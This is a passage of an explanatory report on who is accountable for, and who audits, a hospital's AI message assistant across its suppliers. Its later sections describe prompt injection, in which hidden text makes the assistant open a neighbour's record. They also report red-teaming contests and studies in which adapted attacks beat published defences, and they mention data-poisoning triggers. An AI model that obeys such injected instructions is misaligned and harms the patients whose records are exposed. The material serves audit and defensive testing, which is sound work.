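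Microsoft applies this scheme to AI by dividing a service into platform, application and usage layers. Security responsibilities generally belong to whoever performs the task. Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* puts user training, identity and access, and data governance in the usage layer, while plugins and application safety systems are in the application layer. The platform layer includes the model's safety, tuning and training data. A hospital that buys a finished product would mainly be responsible for the usage layer.

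The scheme is easy to follow, but it covers only two parties, Microsoft and its customer. If the application company had built the assistant on Microsoft's platform, it would be the customer, and the scheme would leave out the hospital. Microsoft's rule also tends to treat the company that operates a control as the one accountable for it, but for the hospital's log those are different companies.

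Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products such as its Copilot assistants, because these leave the customer with the least to design and secure. This is reasonable advice for a hospital with no AI engineers, although Microsoft has a commercial interest in giving it.

CoSAI uses five layers: business and usage, information, application, platform, and model. It also describes eight kinds of actor and distinguishes the party accountable for a component from the parties responsible for work on it. For plugins and data connections, for example, the application developer is accountable and the organisation that uses the product is responsible. This resembles the distinction between owner and contributor, and makes the scheme more useful than Microsoft's for a service with several suppliers.

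CoSAI says that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but it breaks this rule, for example by marking accountability for retrieved documents on a development platform as "shared". Its overview of service types is even harder to use, because it describes every layer of rented bare infrastructure as both "customer-owned" and "provider-managed". The first label means that the customer has full accountability, and the second means that the provider owns and operates the layer. The detailed tables are clearer and assign the computers, storage and networks to the provider.

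The rule also fails for highly autonomous agents. CoSAI grades autonomy from L0, where a person does everything, to L5, where people review the agent's decisions only afterwards. The assistant's clinical drafts wait for a nurse's review, so they fit L2, where the application company is accountable for the agent's behaviour. Its appointment replies go out unreviewed, which is closer to L4, where the application company shares accountability with the provider of the agent platform. All three wrong-record replies concerned appointments, so accountability would be split for the task where the hospital most needs a single accountable party.

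The grades are more helpful for deciding how often to test. At L2, CoSAI wants organisations to check each quarter that a person can override the agent. At L4, it wants them to test the emergency stop every month or after each deployment. The hospital could ask the application company to demonstrate each month that it can stop appointment replies while nurses keep using the clinical drafts.

None of these schemes deals fully with companies that supply data. If the assistant checks drug interactions in an outdated database that the application company licenses, say one six months old, it could give dangerous advice even though the model and the platform work as intended. Neither the Cloud Security Alliance nor Microsoft has a separate role for the database's publisher. CoSAI describes data providers and makes them responsible for quality, provenance and privacy, but omits them from the columns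 of its matrices. In the hospital's table, the application company should own the control for keeping drug data current, because it chose the database, and a fifth column could show the publisher as a contributor.

CoSAI says that existing three-layer schemes don't address training data governance, but Microsoft's list includes it in the platform layer. CoSAI and Microsoft disagree more seriously about who is responsible for a model after a customer has trained it further.

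### When EU law makes a user the provider

A contract that divides up the work can't always decide who has a legal duty. The EU's AI Act puts most duties for high-risk systems on the provider, roughly the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has fewer. Article 25 sets out when someone further down the chain takes over the provider's duties.

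Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, lists three ways a deployer can become a provider: putting its own brand on a third party's system, substantially modifying it, and turning it to a high-risk use. If the hospital were in the EU, the third would be the easiest to trigger by accident. The Act lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. If the hospital changed a few lines of instructions so that the message assistant decided which emergency patients a doctor should see first, it could become the provider of a high-risk system.

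The other two cases apply only to a system that is already high-risk. If the hospital bought a triage tool and offered it to neighbouring clinics under its own name, it would take on the provider's duties. Retraining the tool on the hospital's past cases could have the same effect, if the maker hadn't planned for the retraining and it affected the tool's compliance.

Under Article 25 as the EU adopted it in 2024, the original provider stops being the provider of that system but must still cooperate with the new provider and supply the information and technical access it reasonably needs. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The application company therefore has good reason to write "not for emergency triage" into its contract. A hospital that ignored those words could have a provider's duties and no right to the company's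 help. An assessor should compare what the contract allows with what the hospital's staff do with the assistant.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments postponed them. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

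### Fine-tuned models, downloaded models and companies with several roles

Suppose the hospital uses the platform to train the laboratory's model further on its nurses' replies. This fine-tuning might make the drafts sound more like the hospital's staff, but it could also weaken the model's refusals, so someone has to repeat the safety tests. CoSAI makes the model provider accountable for fine-tuning and the application developer responsible for doing it. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence overview* says that customers own fine-tuning on development platforms, but also that Microsoft shares responsibility for tuning.

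The hospital should be responsible for the repeat tests because it chose the replies, which the laboratory may never have seen. A laboratory can't answer for the effects of data it cannot inspect, but it remains responsible for the original model and for accurately documenting its weaknesses. Whoever runs the training service must also keep one customer's data out of another's training job, which the Cloud Security Alliance covers in AIS-13, its control for isolated environments.

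The hospital isn't a model provider under the Cloud Security Alliance's definition, which involves distributing models, because it keeps this one to itself. But the risks come from the training, so the assessor should still add the relevant model-provider controls to the hospital's audit, such as checking where the training data came from and testing the model against attacks before release.

If the laboratory bought both the platform company and the application company, one company would hold all three roles. The hospital would then have a single company to complain to, and that company could no longer blame another supplier's product. But a control can be left without an owner between two departments as easily as between two firms. The merged company might also give its assessor only the application to examine, because that is the product on the invoice. The hospital's table should therefore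 keep all its columns, with a named person in charge of each.

Combining the roles also removes a useful check. An independent platform company has a commercial reason to test the laboratory's model and complain about it, whereas a platform department within the laboratory's own company may have reasons to keep quiet. A company that takes responsibility for a whole system also doesn't necessarily operate every part of it. Microsoft takes operational responsibility for Copilot's full application stack, but Microsoft 365 Copilot uses foundation models from OpenAI, according to Microsoft's overview.

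Models that anyone can download are harder to fit into the table. If the application company replaced the laboratory's model with one of these and ran it on rented computers, the model's developer might not know. The developer couldn't withdraw a faulty version or monitor how the assistant used the model, so it couldn't carry out its duty under AIS-11 to watch for suspicious use.

CoSAI gives an organisation that runs its own model in this way full accountability for the model's behaviour and the governance of its training data. This is fair for behaviour, since the application company can test the model, filter its output, or choose a different one. But it can't govern how somebody else selected the data two years ago. Naming it as the owner would make the table look complete even though no party listed there had governed that selection.

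It would be more honest to leave that row without an owner and give the application company a control it can operate. The company could verify the developer's digital signature on the download, read whatever the developer has published about the training data, and test the model for planted triggers. Because these checks could miss a well-hidden trigger, a manager should then decide in writing whether to accept the remaining risk.

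In its separate table for prompts, CoSAI makes the model provider responsible for built-in guardrails even when the customer runs everything else. This works for the model as the provider published it. If the application company fine-tunes the model and weakens its guardrails, the provider could fairly say the model is no longer its own.

### When each party blames another

Suppose a patient's message contains hidden text telling the assistant to look up a neighbour's phone number instead of the sender's. The assistant obeys, opens the neighbour's record, and includes the date of the neighbour's scan in its reply. The limit of one record per message doesn't prevent this, because the assistant opens only one record. The laboratory correctly says that the application should never have let the model choose the number. The platform company is right that it looked up the number it received, and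 the application company is right that the model should have ignored the instruction. All three also correctly point out that the hospital let appointment replies go out without a nurse checking them.

CoSAI works through a similar case, in which hidden instructions get a chatbot to expose personal data. It holds the model provider accountable for the model's weakness to such instructions, the platform provider for containing the damage, the application developer for checking input and limiting access to data, and the organisation that uses the chatbot for deciding which data it may reach. The parties list the controls that failed and identify who must repair each, rather than looking for one culprit.

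This approach is sensible, but it depends on a list that the parties agreed on before the incident, because afterwards each has a reason to describe its own duties as narrowly as possible. CoSAI also leaves penalties and remedies to laws and contracts, so the hospital can't use its scheme to determine who should pay.

An assessor can replay the message and change one component at a time, such as by swapping in a different model, sending every reply to a nurse, or having the platform take the patient's identity from the portal login instead of from the model. Each change might stop the leak, so the assessor can learn which parties were able to prevent it, but not which of them was responsible for doing so.

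The experiment can also show which repair is most reliable. If the assessor tries 50 versions of the hidden instruction, a different model might still obey six of them, and a hurried nurse might miss a few. Taking the identity from the login should stop all 50, because the model no longer chooses whose record to open. It would also solve the problem of shared phones, provided each family member has a separate login.

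Someone has to take charge while the companies disagree. The Cloud Security Alliance expects the orchestration provider to keep a register of findings across all components, have a procedure for problems that cross company boundaries, and write repair deadlines into its agreements. The provider sees most of the traffic, but it has no contract with the hospital and may not hear about a patient's complaint.

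The application company is a better choice because it deals with both the hospital and the suppliers. The hospital's contract could state that the application company is responsible for every finding until another party accepts it in writing, and that the repair deadline keeps running during a dispute. This is harsh on the application company when the laboratory is at fault. The company can ask for the same clause in its contracts with suppliers, though a laboratory with thousands of customers may well refuse.

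## Relying on a supplier's audit report

The hospital's assessor can examine the hospital's settings and its nurses' approvals, but she has no right to inspect the platform company or the laboratory, so she relies on other assessors' reports about them. The application company's assessor has much the same problem, because that company buys its platform from someone else.

### Carve-outs and inclusive reports

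Accountants have two ways of dealing with a supplier's controls, both defined in a standard on service providers from Australia's auditing standards board, the AUASB. Under the *inclusive method*, the audited company describes its supplier's relevant controls along with its own, and the auditor examines both. Under the *carve-out method*, the company describes what the supplier does but leaves out the supplier's controls, which the auditor doesn't examine. SOC 2 reports use the same two methods, and management chooses between them, according to a comparison published by the US Department of Labor (2022).

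An inclusive report on the message assistant would be convenient for the hospital, because one assessor would have tested both the application and the platform's record lookup. But the platform company would have to open its systems to the application company's assessor, and to the assessor of every other customer that asked. Lorraine notes in *Complementary Subservice Organization Controls* that the inclusive method isn't commonly used.

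Under the AUASB definition, a carve-out audit still covers the company's own controls for monitoring its supplier, which may include reading the supplier's audit report. The application company's assessor should therefore ask who read the platform company's report and what they did about any problems in it, since a copy on file would be weak evidence that anyone had read it.

Reports with carve-outs make assumptions about other parties. *Complementary supplier controls* (accountants say "complementary subservice organization controls") are controls the audited company expects its supplier to operate. Schneider Downs' *How Subservice Organizations Are Presented in SOC Reports* explains that the company must describe the types of control it expects. *Complementary user controls* are controls the company assumes its customers will operate. For example, the application company can keep strangers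 out of the assistant's settings only if the hospital closes the accounts of staff who leave. The assessor's conclusion depends on the hospital doing this, but the assessor hasn't checked whether it does.

### Forty controls and three clean reports

Suppose the assistant needs 40 controls, and each of the three suppliers has an audit report with no adverse findings.

| Report | Controls to cover | Tested | Left to others |
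|---|---|---|---|
| Application company | 40 | 22 | 12 to the platform company, 6 to the hospital |
| Platform company | 12 | 8 | 4 to the laboratory |
| Laboratory | 4 | 2 | – |

The three assessors tested 32 controls (22 + 8 + 2). If the hospital commissions no audit of its own, nobody tests the other eight, a fifth of the total. These are the hospital's own six controls and two that the laboratory's assessor left out. The assessors made no mistakes, since each reported accurately on the controls in scope.

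The hospital's six controls might cover who can change the settings, when departing staff lose their accounts, which replies can go out without a nurse's review, whether nurses read the drafts, which internet addresses can connect to the record system, and whether anyone monitors for unusually large record exports. The laboratory's two might be deleting patients' messages after 30 days and warning customers before it changes a model. Perhaps the laboratory's assessor tested deletion only for the laboratory's own chat product, while the platform company assumed the test also covered messages from its platform. To find this gap, someone has to compare the four controls the platform company expects of the laboratory with the tests in the laboratory's report.

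The hospital's contract entitles it to only the first report, which would let it confirm that 22 controls were tested, little more than half. The platform company's report would raise that to 30 and the laboratory's to 32. In its implementation guidance, the Cloud Security Alliance advises customers to address the whole AI supply chain in their audit policies, including their providers' suppliers. To follow this advice, a hospital needs a contract that requires the application company to obtain the other two reports and pass them on.

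Eight is also a minimum, because the 40 include only the controls that somebody wrote down. Nobody was responsible for checking that a phone number identifies one patient, so that check would probably appear in none of the three reports. The count also gives every control equal weight, though patients might reasonably care more about whether the laboratory deletes their messages than about any ten of the controls that passed.

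### How to read the report

Suppose the application company sends the hospital its SOC 2 report in early December 2026. The hospital could work through it in this order:

1. Find the services and models it names. The assessor examined version 3 of the assistant with last winter's model, but the hospital has used version 4 with a newer model since September. The tests of staff logins probably still apply. The tests of how the assistant handles messages may not.

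2. Check the type and the period. In the AUASB standard, a *type 1* report concerns whether the company described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date. A *type 2* report also concerns whether the controls worked throughout a period, and it includes the auditor's tests and results. This one is type 2 and runs from 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026. A type 1 report dated 30 June would be no evidence that the software had held back clinical replies in March.

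3. List the exclusions. The hospital should write down every supplier whose controls the company carved out, and ask for that supplier's report. It should also look for components that are missing altogether, such as the unlisted model that sorts messages. With a carve-out, the reader at least knows whom to ask.

4. Read the opinion, then the exceptions. An *exception* is a case in which the auditor found that a control didn't work as described. The audit firm Schellman suggests asking whether the opinion was unqualified, meaning free of reservations, and whether any exception affects the reader's own service. An assessor might find that 3 of 25 former employees had kept their access for a week too long and still give an unqualified opinion. The hospital should worry more if those three could read patients' messages.

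5. Copy out the controls that the company assumes of its customers, and put a name beside each. Schellman would have the reader ask whether its organisation has these controls and also whether it performs them effectively. The second question is easy to skip. The hospital may have a perfectly good rule about closing leavers' accounts that its IT department remembers only every January.

6. Count the time since the period ended, here more than five months. Companies often cover such a gap with a *bridge letter*, in which management states that nothing important has changed. An accountancy study guide, Open Exam Prep's *Service Organizations, SOC Reports, and CUECs*, warns that such a letter isn't audit evidence and generally isn't sufficient on its own. The application company's letter should at the very least mention the new model.

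The hospital then has to follow up on what it finds. The Cloud Security Alliance expects customers to track whether their suppliers fix the critical findings in their reports, and to confirm that each fix addresses the risk in the customer's own use. To follow up on the late account closures, the hospital could ask for a current list of everyone who can read its patients' messages.

### Inheriting a supplier's test results

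A company can also *inherit* a control, which means using its supplier's test result in its own assessment. HITRUST, a certification body whose security framework is common in American health care, has a formal system for this. Its AI security certification has up to 44 requirements, which an assessor checks as part of a broader HITRUST assessment. HITRUST has marked how far a company can inherit each one from its AI supplier:

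| Inheritance | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | Design the application so that people can intervene |
| Partial | 21 | Log the AI system's inputs and outputs |
| Full | 4 | Restrict access to the model |

As HITRUST emphasises, 57% of the requirements are at least partially inheritable, but only four, or 9%, are fully inheritable. When a requirement is partially inherited, each company typically does the work on its own part of the system. For instance, the platform company might log what it sends to the model, while the application company logs what patients see. HITRUST also says that health companies may be able to inherit 85% of the requirements in a HITRUST assessment from a certified cloud provider. AI security is harder to inherit, probably because so much depends on how the application uses the model.

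To let a customer inherit its scores, a supplier must join HITRUST's programme and complete an assessment that includes the AI requirements. According to HITRUST's *External Inheritance*, the supplier must also publish that assessment in HITRUST's system and approve each inheritance request. The customer's assessment can then use all or part of the supplier's score. Under an advisory HITRUST issued in 2016, an inherited control should need no further testing if the supplier's assessment is still valid and in good standing.

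The customer may also have to meet conditions before relying on a supplier's results. The cloud company AWS lets customers inherit its results only if they use the services its assessment covered and apply certain controls themselves (complementary user controls).

HITRUST's *Why use inheritance instead of other methods of control reliance* presents the system as a remedy for supplier reports that lack detail, and for carve-outs that companies have to make because a supplier won't share its report. HITRUST sells the system, but the argument is reasonable. An assessor who has to score each requirement is more likely to notice that the laboratory never tested deletion for the platform. But a mistake in one supplier's assessment can spread to every company that inherits the result.

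The hospital couldn't get this certificate, because HITRUST doesn't certify organisations that only use AI systems deployed by others. The application company could, but its certificate would not cover the usage layer, which includes staff training, so the hospital would still have to arrange tests of its own six controls.

### The Salesloft Drift compromise

In August 2025 an attacker used access tokens from an AI chatbot to copy data from hundreds of companies. The chatbot, Drift, lets visitors to a company's website ask questions. Salesloft, a sales-software firm, had bought its maker the year before, according to The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub*. Many customers had connected Drift to their Salesforce accounts, where they kept sales contacts and support cases. Drift held OAuth tokens that let it use these accounts without a password.

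Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the findings of an investigation by the security firm Mandiant. From March to June 2025, the attacker had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, and downloaded material from it. The attacker then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment, took the customers' tokens, and used them between 8 and 18 August to export data from customers' Salesforce accounts.

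Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, report that the attacker searched the stolen data for passwords and cloud access keys, and that the problem didn't come from a vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform. The attacker also used stolen tokens for Drift's email connection to open a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The software company Elastic found that its Salesforce data was unaffected but the email connection had exposed one of its mailboxes. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

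Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, reported that the attacker first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August, explored it for several days, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of this on 23 August. It found 104 access tokens for its own services in the stolen text, saw no suspicious use of them, and replaced them. Some of Cloudflare's customers had pasted sensitive details into support requests, so the theft put them at risk even if they had never used the Drift chatbot.

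Before it disclosed the breach, Salesloft stated on its *Security & Compliance* page that an outside firm conducted SOC 2 Type 2 examinations of both the Salesloft and Drift platforms every year. The reports aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether the auditors tested how Drift stored its customers' tokens. The latest report could also have been accurate if it covered 2024, because the attacker's known activity began in March 2025.

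Tests of token storage and of access to the company's code belonged in Drift's report because no customer could inspect either. The case for holding Salesforce responsible is weaker, since its software accepted valid tokens, as it should. But Salesforce had listed Drift in its app marketplace, so it had some opportunity to vet the product.

The rest belonged in an audit of the customer. Each customer had given Drift access to its Salesforce data, and an assessor could have asked how much of that data Drift could open, from which internet addresses, and who would notice a large export. The Cloud Security Alliance has since published audit steps for AI customers that include checks on token storage, logs of access to providers' interfaces, and risks in the supply chain behind those interfaces. An assessor following carve-outs from one report to the next could easily have missed the connection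 between Drift and Salesforce, because both were suppliers to the customer, which had chosen to link them.

A Salesloft customer could probably have blocked the attacker by accepting Drift traffic only from known internet addresses, if it had the list beforehand. Salesloft told customers after the breach that all genuine Drift traffic should come from those addresses, and the attacker used others. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) therefore seems too generous to the victims in arguing that they could not detect the breach because the activity ran through an app they had already approved. Cloudflare, which accepted its share of the blame ("We are responsible for the choice of tools we use"), now recommends restricting traffic by address, narrowing permissions and setting alerts for large exports.

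A narrow assessment can be more useful here than another general report. Clari hired GuidePoint Security to examine its authentication and authorisation controls because of recent attacks that used stolen tokens. The hospital could commission a similar assessment of the token that lets the platform open the hospital's record system. The assessor could create a test token with the same permissions, use it from a laptop outside the platform's network, and check whether the record system rejects it.

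### What a small clinic can do

The Cloud Security Alliance says customers shouldn't rely solely on their providers' audits, and the European Banking Authority has a similar rule for banks. Banks may use a supplier's certificates and audit reports, but over time they should also carry out their own audit or appoint an auditor (summarised in Rummel, 2019, *Guidelines on outsourcing*). A bank that relies on a supplier's report still has overall responsibility, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The Authority has since proposed broader guidelines, which would exclude services covered by DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms (Mondaq, *Third Party Risk Management*).

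Banks have audit departments, but a clinic with two doctors, a nurse, a receptionist and a part-time manager might use the same message assistant. The Cloud Security Alliance would want an annual independent assessment of the clinic's AI use, overseen by a board committee or an equivalent body. The clinic has no board, and the assessment could easily cost more than the assistant. As written, the rule is unrealistic for a clinic this small.

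The clinic can still follow the most important part of it, which is not to treat a supplier's report as evidence about the clinic's own controls. The clinic has only six controls. In a day, the manager could compare the list of accounts with the payroll, check how long the nurse had each of 30 drafts on screen before approving it, and find out which replies go out without her approval. The manager could also send test messages from two invented patients who share a phone number, and might well find the fault that three professional assessors missed.

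The manager probably chose some of those settings, so they would be reviewing their own decisions. Two neighbouring clinics could improve on this by having their managers check each other's settings with invented patients, under a confidentiality agreement. Neither manager would then have past decisions to defend, though this still wouldn't be a professional audit.

A clinic on its own can do very little about the laboratory's two untested controls. It would need a *pooled audit*, in which several customers of one supplier jointly arrange an audit. The customers can carry it out themselves or appoint someone else, as Rummel explains. The European Banking Authority recommended pooled audits in 2017 to reduce the burden on both customers and cloud providers, according to RPC's *EBA encourages banks to pool their resources for cloud audits*. If 40 hospitals and clinics split the cost of a $60,000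 audit equally, each would pay $1,500, although the hospitals should probably pay more than the clinics.

The greater benefit may be bargaining power. The application company can ignore one clinic that asks for the laboratory's report, but 40 customers asking for it would be much harder to ignore.

A pooled audit works best for the parts of the service that all its members share. One test of the default phone-number lookup would have helped all 40. The members could also pay for a common set of invented patients and test messages, which each clinic could try on its own settings. But they would have to agree on what to test, and a fertility clinic may have different priorities from a sports-injury clinic. Rummel also warns that an audit of a system with many customers must not endanger another customer's service or confidential data. And if the assessor makes a serious mistake, it misleads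 all 40 members.

Some American health organisations already share part of this work through Health3PT, an initiative that has adopted HITRUST's assessments of suppliers, according to a promotional post on the Cloud Security Alliance website. This could save a clinic from sending every supplier its own questionnaire. The clinic's manager would still have to check the nurse's approvals and the accounts of staff who have left.

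## Adversarial testing within an audit

*Adversarial testing*, or red teaming, imitates an attacker, such as someone who wants a neighbour's test results and keeps rewriting their message to a clinic's assistant until something works. The messages a clinic manager writes as two invented patients show only how the assistant treats honest people.

An assessor can check that the company attacks its own system and repairs what it finds, or can attack the system directly. A company could do well on the first test while doing badly on the second. Suppose the application company ran four red-team exercises last year. An assessor checking the company's testing would read the four reports, follow a few findings through to their repairs, and conclude that the company has a working programme. An assessor attacking the system would send the assistant hidden instructions and report whether it followed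 them.

The AI Controls Matrix covers adversarial testing most directly in three controls. AIS-05 requires a strategy for testing applications, with criteria for accepting new versions. AIS-09 requires companies to validate, filter or block harmful inputs, and AIS-10 requires the same for outputs. Under AIS-05, the Cloud Security Alliance has a model provider's auditor ensure that adversarial testing takes place and that the provider deals with the findings. Under AIS-09 and AIS-10, the auditor confirms that the provider holds regular red-team exercises and checks whether they led to better controls. The Cloud Security Alliance gives customers' auditors much the same steps, so it expects the hospital to run its own exercises.

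The Cloud Security Alliance lists 69 audit steps under these three controls for the four AI roles, and none plainly calls for an attack. A few are ambiguous. One step for application providers has the auditor "verify the technical input validation solutions against AI-specific threats", which could mean sending hostile messages or only reading about the filter that should stop them. The clearest exception is the simulation of a misbehaving agent under AIS-11.

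### Whether checking the company's tests is enough

There is a decent case for leaving adversarial testing to the company. Its engineers know the system, can test every release, and can look inside the system while an attack runs, whereas an assessor may have two weeks a year. Auditors in other fields also spend much of their time checking others' work. An accountant, for example, usually examines a bank's fraud controls without trying to defeat them.

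The company also chooses the attacks, and even an honest company can choose weak ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks*, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. But developers of such defences commonly test against a fixed list of old attacks, or use a generic automated search with little computing power.

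Nasr and colleagues instead adapted their attacks to each defence. They used several kinds of automated search and also held a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed against over 90% of the adapted attacks. Two defences that add instructions or markings to the text the model reads had let through as few as 1% of a standard set of attacks, but let through more than 95% of the adapted ones. For a defence trained into the model itself, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. One detector of malicious text did somewhat better, letting through 71% of the adapted attacks.

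The inventors had run tests and had recorded and published the results, and nothing here suggests that they cheated. An assessor following AIS-05 would look for roughly these steps, and could have approved nearly all of these defences.

A company can also report a weakness accurately and still leave readers with the wrong impression. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticises Anthropic for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". An assessor who relies on a company's tests should therefore read the results tables before the summary.

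For a service that can open medical records, the assessor should both review the company's own tests and run new attacks. The company's reports can cover the whole year, and the assessor can rerun a sample of the company's attacks to check the results. The assessor should spend the remaining time trying to cause the two or three worst outcomes with its own attacks. The Cloud Security Alliance doesn't require a company to pay for those attacks, so the hospital should put them in the contract.

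### Classes of attack and who can test them

Assessors for different parties in the supply chain can test different attacks. The table lists the main types of attack, most of which the Cloud Security Alliance names in its audit steps.

| Layer | Class of attack | Example in the hospital's service | Whose assessor can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Evasion: an input that the model misreads | A clinical question passes as an administrative one, so the reply skips the nurse | Any party's, by sending messages |
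| Model | Data poisoning: corrupted training examples | The model recommends one brand of tablet whenever a certain phrase appears | The laboratory's |
| Model | Extraction: queries that copy the model or recover its training data | A rival collects enough answers to imitate the model | The laboratory's, with help from the platform company |
| Model | Misuse: harmful requests from someone with legitimate access | A patient gets the assistant to write a false sick note | The laboratory's or the application company's |
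| Orchestration | Prompt injection | Hidden text makes the assistant look up a neighbour | The platform company's, or the hospital's through the portal |
| Orchestration | Excess permissions | The assistant can cancel scans but only needs to read the calendar | The platform company's |
| Application | Unsafe handling of outputs | A nurse's browser runs code contained in a draft reply | The application company's |
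| Application | Data leakage | A reply includes another patient's details | The application company's or the hospital's |
| Customer | Poor configuration or careless use | A nurse approves a dangerous draft unread | The hospital's |

Data poisoning is the hardest of these to test from outside. A poisoned model can behave normally until a particular phrase appears, and the hospital's assessor could send messages for years without using that phrase. The laboratory's assessor can add a few harmless, marked examples to a copy of the training data and see whether the laboratory's filters catch them.

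An assessor can find excess permissions by comparing lists, but an attack can show managers why they matter.

At the hospital, the assessor could put an obviously wrong draft for an invented patient into a nurse's queue and see whether she approves it. The hospital should agree beforehand not to discipline anyone over the result, or staff will have good reason to resent the audit.

One hidden instruction can pass through all the layers, so they are less separate than the table implies. The Cloud Security Alliance wants the platform company's routine penetration tests to cover both individual services and their interactions. The hospital's assessor can send messages through the whole chain, but every other company whose systems they will reach should give written permission first. The assessor should use a copy of the service with invented patients, so that a successful attack doesn't expose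 real patients' data.

### The 2025 agent red-teaming competition

In March and April 2025, the security firm Gray Swan ran a public contest to attack AI agents, sponsored by the British government's AI Security Institute and several AI laboratories. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with simulated tools, rules for the agent and a forbidden result. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's record. AI systems judged the attempts first, and participants could appeal to human experts.

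More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and attackers got every model to break its rules in every kind of task it faced. The usual summary of such tests is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that reach a goal defined in advance. *Indirect* attacks, hidden in material such as a web page or a log file, succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Part of this gap may come from differences between the scenarios. Even so, an assessor who only types messages into the patient portal, and never hides an attack in a referral letter the assistant will read, could miss the kind of attack more likely to succeed.

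Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. With one attack per scenario, each model broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. With 10 to 100 attacks per scenario, most models failed in nearly all scenarios. The attacks had all worked on some model before, so the figures don't show how well an average attacker would do.

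Results like these go out of date quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a web summary of results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate near zero, even after 100 attempts, on 19 scenarios from the same benchmark. The model may well be much harder to attack. But people had known about this kind of attack for some time by then, and the inventors of the 12 broken defences had also reported low success rates for familiar attacks.

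### How to design the test

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 464 participants attacked 13 models. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The contest is a good model for an audit because its organisers set out the rules in unusual detail.

The plan should start with the *threat*, meaning who might attack and what they want. For the hospital, the attacker could be a patient with an ordinary portal account who wants an acquaintance's test results, or a stranger who sends in a forged referral letter. A tester who considers only the patient may never think of attaching a document.

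*Access* is what the attacker can see and change. In the contest, attackers controlled one piece of content, such as an email. They could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know that much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. Generous access still makes sense in a two-week audit, because a real attacker may have a year to find out the same things. Access can also change the result. Against one of the 12 defences, an automated search by Nasr and colleagues succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with it.

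The assessor should write down the *goal* of an attack before testing begins. Otherwise a tester may count a rude poem as a breach, or the company may argue afterwards that a leak wasn't a leak. "The platform's log shows that the assistant opened a record other than the sender's" is a good goal because software can check it.

Adding one condition to the definition of a successful attack can greatly change the success rate. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of those also stayed hidden, so its rate was 8.5%. The hospital should count both hidden and visible attacks, since a neighbour's record is exposed either way.

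The plan also needs to set the number of attempts for each goal and define what counts as an attempt. In one competition, contestants made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634 of them for judging, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions, so a success rate means little unless the report gives the denominator. The assessor should also report how many goals the attackers reached. Only 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

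*Scoring* in most of the contest's scenarios combined a software check of the agent's actions with a language model's grade of its reply. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can fool AI graders too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. At the hospital, the assessor can use the log to confirm which record the assistant opened. A person should read the replies that the AI grader scored with low confidence, plus a sample of those it passed, because it can miss a leak.

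Success rates don't measure how serious each successful attack is, so the assessor needs a separate severity scale. It could cover what the attacker learns, how many patients are affected, and whether the hospital would notice. An attack that exports 5,000 records but works only once in 500 attempts should rank above one that often reveals the time of a neighbour's eye test.

The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors verify that model providers retested repaired models, under adversarial conditions where applicable. Repeating the original attack once isn't enough. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same, unrepaired models and found that many no longer worked. Even if a repair did nothing, an attack that works half the time would have a 50% chance of failing a single retest, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing ten in a row.

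The retest should also vary the attack, since a filter may block only the original wording. It should include ordinary messages too, because a filter that rejected every message containing a phone number might stop the attack but would also stop patients from updating their contact details.

### How the chances add up

Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of success, and the attempts don't affect one another. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the chance of at least one success is:

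> 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Almost 100% |

If a filter stops 99% of attacks, an attacker with 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting past it at least once. If the portal has no message limit, 100 attempts might take one afternoon. The hospital could reduce its risk without changing the filter by limiting how many messages an account can send.

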